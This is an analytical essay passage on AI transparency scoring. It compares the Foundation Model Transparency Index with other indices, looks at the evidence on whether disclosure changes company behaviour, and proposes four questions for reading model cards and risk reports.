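The average score in 2025 was 40.7. IBM earned 95 points, the most in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney earned 14 each.

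| Topic | Average share of points earned |
| --- | --- |
| Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and water | 26% |
| Who uses the model and with what effect | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Release, including change logs and terms of use | 69% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
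| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% |

Companies are most open about what customers need to know to use a model, such as safeguards for products built on it, terms of use and rules on acceptable use. They have reasons to withhold details of training data, since several of them face copyright lawsuits, and of computing power, which competitors would like to know. But disclosure is possible, since IBM earned all 34 points for data, computing power and other resources. It also published the cost of one model, about $10 million. That model was small, however, and a frontier developer would give away more by answering the same questions.

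Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time, and three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. None revealed how much of the test material was also in the training data.

The total score can mislead someone who mainly cares about safety. Every indicator has equal weight, so disclosing how much water the training used counts as much as disclosing risk thresholds. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72 and OpenAI scored 35, but OpenAI earned seven points and Writer four on the ten indicators about risks and the model's own safeguards. Those ten indicators are more useful than the total to a reader concerned with safety.

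### How much of the fall from 58 to 40 is real

The average index score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just over 40 in 2025. Changes in the index explain much of both the rise and the fall, which could otherwise look like companies disclosing more and then less.

In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same 100 indicators as in 2023 but asked companies to write reports for the first time. Information that companies released during this process added 14.2 points to the average score, accounting for most of the rise since 2023. Without it, the average would have been about 44, only seven points higher than the year before.

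Three things changed at once in 2025. The researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, altered 36 and kept nine unchanged. Five developers left the index and four joined. Two companies that stayed, Anthropic and Mistral, no longer wrote their own reports. Comparing the nine companies with scores in both years can separate some of these effects.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
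| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Average of the nine | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

The overall average fell by 17.2 points, from 57.9 to 40.7, and almost two-thirds of the fall came from a change in which developers were on the list. The loss of five developers, which had averaged 62.6, accounts for 2.6 points, and the addition of four, which averaged only 21.5, accounts for 8.5. Lower scores among the nine that stayed account for the remaining 6.1.

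The other 6.1 points still reflect a mix of real changes, different questions and a different way of collecting answers. For the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average fell by only 1.9 points, from 56.0 to 54.1.

Seven of the nine companies lost points, and the median fell from 55 to 41. The average doesn't reflect this decline because IBM and Writer pull it up.

The effect of the new indicators is the hardest to separate. Comparing scores on the nine unchanged indicators would be the cleanest method, but Wan and colleagues give no total for these, only examples of what companies stopped disclosing. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power, but neither did so in 2025. Meta had disclosed how many chips it used to train its model, but in 2025 it gave only the type of chip and the total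 hours.

Meta's drop from 60 to 31 seems to reflect a largely real decline in disclosure. Meta wrote its own report both times, lost points in all three parts of the index, and published no technical report for Llama 4, though it had published one for Llama 2. Mistral's drop from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret. The researchers compiled its 2025 report and scored Medium 3, a closed model, whereas the 2024 edition scored the open-weight Mistral 7B. Mistral had become less open about its flagship, but some of the 37-point drop may reflect information it would have supplied if it had taken part.

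Most of these companies seem to have disclosed less in 2025, and two seem to have disclosed much more. It is not known exactly how much the new questions contributed to the 17-point fall, but that figure greatly overstates the change at any fixed group of companies.

In July 2026, the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest. (Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) is the journal version of the same study.) The scores therefore cover older models, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. They also predate the effects of the EU rule requiring developers to publish a summary of their training content. Wan and colleagues expect that rule to raise scores on data.

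### Why other scorers reach different verdicts

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes a fully automated way to score disclosures. Software searches for public documents on a model, and three AI models classify each topic by majority vote as covered in detail, merely mentioned or absent. Safety tests and severe risks make up 45% of the score, while hardware, software and energy use make up 5%. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. The largest gaps were in tests for deception, hallucination and child safety.

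This is cheap enough to repeat after every release, but Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human graders. The Transparency Index team has compared an AI agent's findings with those of its researchers. For each company, the agent found useful information that the researchers had missed on about 13 indicators, and missed information that they had found on about eight. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, which experts had to remove. Automated scoring is probably better at finding documents than at judging them. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that companies could also learn to write for the software.

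*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 AI agents, rather than companies, and gives them no overall score. Only four had a system card written for the agent itself, and developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30. A company can therefore document its main model well and still tell customers very little about the agent they use.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades conduct as well as disclosure. Seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas, and gave each company a letter grade in each area. Each expert chose their own weights, and the published grade is the average. Anthropic came first with a C+ overall, although it got a B+ for sharing information.

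The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its views affect some of the indicators. Under information sharing, it assesses companies on whether they answered its own survey and whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. A company could be very open and still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. Individual experts' grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

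Other researchers score only the safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. The policies look better in METR's comparison of twelve safety policies, described earlier, because METR checked whether each element was present, while Stelling and colleagues judged how good it was.

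| Company | Transparency Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Information-sharing grade in the AI Safety Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | B+ |
| Google | 41 | C | B- |
| OpenAI | 35 | C | B- |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F | D- |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | D+ |
| Mistral | 18 | F | D- |
| xAI | 14 | F | D |

Assessments differ most on xAI. The *AI Transparency Atlas* gave it about 80%, similar to Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, while the Transparency Index gave it no points for disclosing risks or model safeguards. Timing explains part of the gap. The Index scored Grok 3, whereas the *Atlas* was compiled after xAI had published a card for Grok 4.1 that concentrated on refusals, attacks and dangerous uses, the topics the *Atlas* weights most heavily. The Future of Life Institute looked beyond the documents and reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. All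 three verdicts could be right, since a company can write a decent card without having much of a safety programme.

OpenAI and DeepSeek are only three points apart in the Transparency Index but far apart in the AI Safety Index. DeepSeek published its weights and more about how it trained its model, while OpenAI published more about risks and safeguards. Meta's transparency score halved, but the company later rose from sixth place to fourth in the AI Safety Index, partly because its new safety framework was more detailed.

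The Transparency Index suits a researcher who wants to reproduce a model, and the AI Agent Index is a good starting point for a customer buying an agent. Someone asking whether a company is behaving responsibly needs something like the AI Safety Index, preferably read alongside the underlying evidence.

### Whether disclosure changes anything

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without Knowing*, list ten limits of transparency, and most of them apply to AI documents. Disclosure achieves little if the people who receive it have no power to act. It can hurt people, for instance by exposing their private data. A company can bury an important fact in a mass of material. Debates about transparency tend to be limited to complete secrecy or complete openness, and they leave individuals to protect themselves with whatever they learn. Openness doesn't reliably create trust, and professionals can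 protect their own position by controlling what outsiders see. People can see a system without understanding it, and some systems are too complex even for their makers to explain. Information can also arrive too late or go out of date.

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) explains that older disclosure laws work only if people receive the information when they are making a decision, understand it and choose differently because of it. The company then has to notice those changed choices and improve in response.

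A well-known example of disclosure is the hygiene grades that Los Angeles restaurants have had to display since 1998. Diners can easily use them because the grade, such as an A or a C, is in the window where they see it before sitting down. Jin and Leslie (2003) estimated that the grades cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%. But when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the data, they traced the drop to the end of a salmonella outbreak in southern California and found no evidence that the grades had reduced illness.

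Drinking water reports provide better evidence on whether disclosure works. A 1996 US law required water suppliers to report on water quality to their customers every year, and larger suppliers had to mail the report to every household. Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated that the mailing requirement cut the larger suppliers' violations of water standards by 30% to 44%. Hardly anyone can switch to another water supplier, so the pressure probably came from complaints, local politics or managers who didn't want to send out bad news. This is encouraging for AI because it suggests that disclosure can work even if few customers change what they buy. However, a water violation is a breach of a fixed legal standard, and most AI risks have no such standard.

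There is little evidence that AI disclosures change purchases. Adding cards to models on Hugging Face moderately increased downloads, as described earlier. In the Transparency Index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses include the three highest scorers and averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for companies that serve both businesses and consumers. Business buyers may demand more information, but these figures don't show that any buyer rejected a model because of what a disclosure said.

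The best evidence that publishing error rates can change a product comes from face recognition. Researchers published the error rates of systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, and about a year later Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested all three again. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. Bommasani and colleagues cite this comparison as a reason to think that public scoring works. But five companies are a small sample, and the three named in the first study may have tuned their systems to a test they already knew. Because outsiders measured and published the errors, the comparison supports independent testing more than it supports model cards.

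Scoring seems to make companies publish more. At the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their model weights had published nothing about how they did it. Some companies disclosed this for the first time during the 2025 Transparency Index, and eight of the 13 companies it covers now do. Outsiders can therefore learn more about these companies' security, but the disclosures don't show that any company's security improved.

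Wan and colleagues also write that policymakers drew on the 2023 edition of the index for the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and for a bill in the US Congress. This is plausible, but the index team is describing its own influence, and one of its leaders helped write the EU's Code of Practice, so the index's effect is hard to separate from his direct involvement. Even if the index did lead to more disclosure rules, that would not show that the rules make anyone safer.

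### When disclosure takes the place of safety

Some critics worry that disclosure can do harm. A company that publishes 200 pages of tests looks responsible, and a government that requires those pages can say it has regulated AI, even if neither has reduced any risk. This criticism applies fairly well to the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, because none of them sets a minimum level of safety.

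The weakening of safety pledges supports this view. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. They made these changes in published frameworks, and they carried on even after outsiders noticed and thought less of them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that began to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

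Defenders of disclosure reply that no other kind of oversight works without it. Auditors need records, regulators need test results before they can set limits, and courts need evidence of what the company knew. Critics also depend on disclosure, since the Future of Life Institute based its grades largely on companies' own model cards, papers and survey answers.

This reply is mostly right, but it supports disclosure to someone who can act on the information, and that may not be the public. Bank supervisors see much that depositors don't, and they can order a bank to change. An AI authority with the full record and the power to stop a release could do more for safety than a large number of people reading a system card. Public disclosure would then only need to let people check whether the authority is doing its work. Some oversight also needs less disclosure than defenders suggest. If a law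 made developers pay for all the harm their models cause, they would have a reason to be careful even if they published nothing, at least for harms small enough that they could afford to pay.

The critics are right about laws that require only publication. Their argument would be a reason to publish less only if the documents made stricter rules less likely, and so far there is little evidence that they do. Illinois, for example, copied California's disclosure duties and also required audits.

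### A test for any card or report

A reader without a scoring team can learn a lot by asking four questions. The last column applies them to Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, one of the most open documents of its kind.

| Question | How to find out | Anthropic's August 2026 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is missing? | Compare the contents with the previous edition and a competitor's. Look for abilities that the company advertises but hasn't tested for risk | It stops at 15 July, a month before publication |
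| What would have counted against release, or against the verdict? | Look for a number or event that the company fixed before it saw the results | Anthropic had a threshold of a twofold research speed-up. The public text put the company below it and left out the estimate of just under two |
| Who checked it? | Find the reviewer's name, what they saw, who paid them and whether the company could edit their text | METR, without payment, reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research. Anthropic could redact non-public information |
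| What was redacted? | Look for marked gaps with reasons, and a statement on whether the conclusion depends on them | Anthropic removed one incident entirely |

A missing answer doesn't prove danger. A small company may have no outside reviewer, and a good reason for a redaction may be impossible to explain fully. But if a document answers none of the four questions, its conclusion is only the company's opinion, even if it includes many pages of results.

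The second question is the most useful for a reader in a hurry, who can check in a minute whether a document states what result would have stopped the release.
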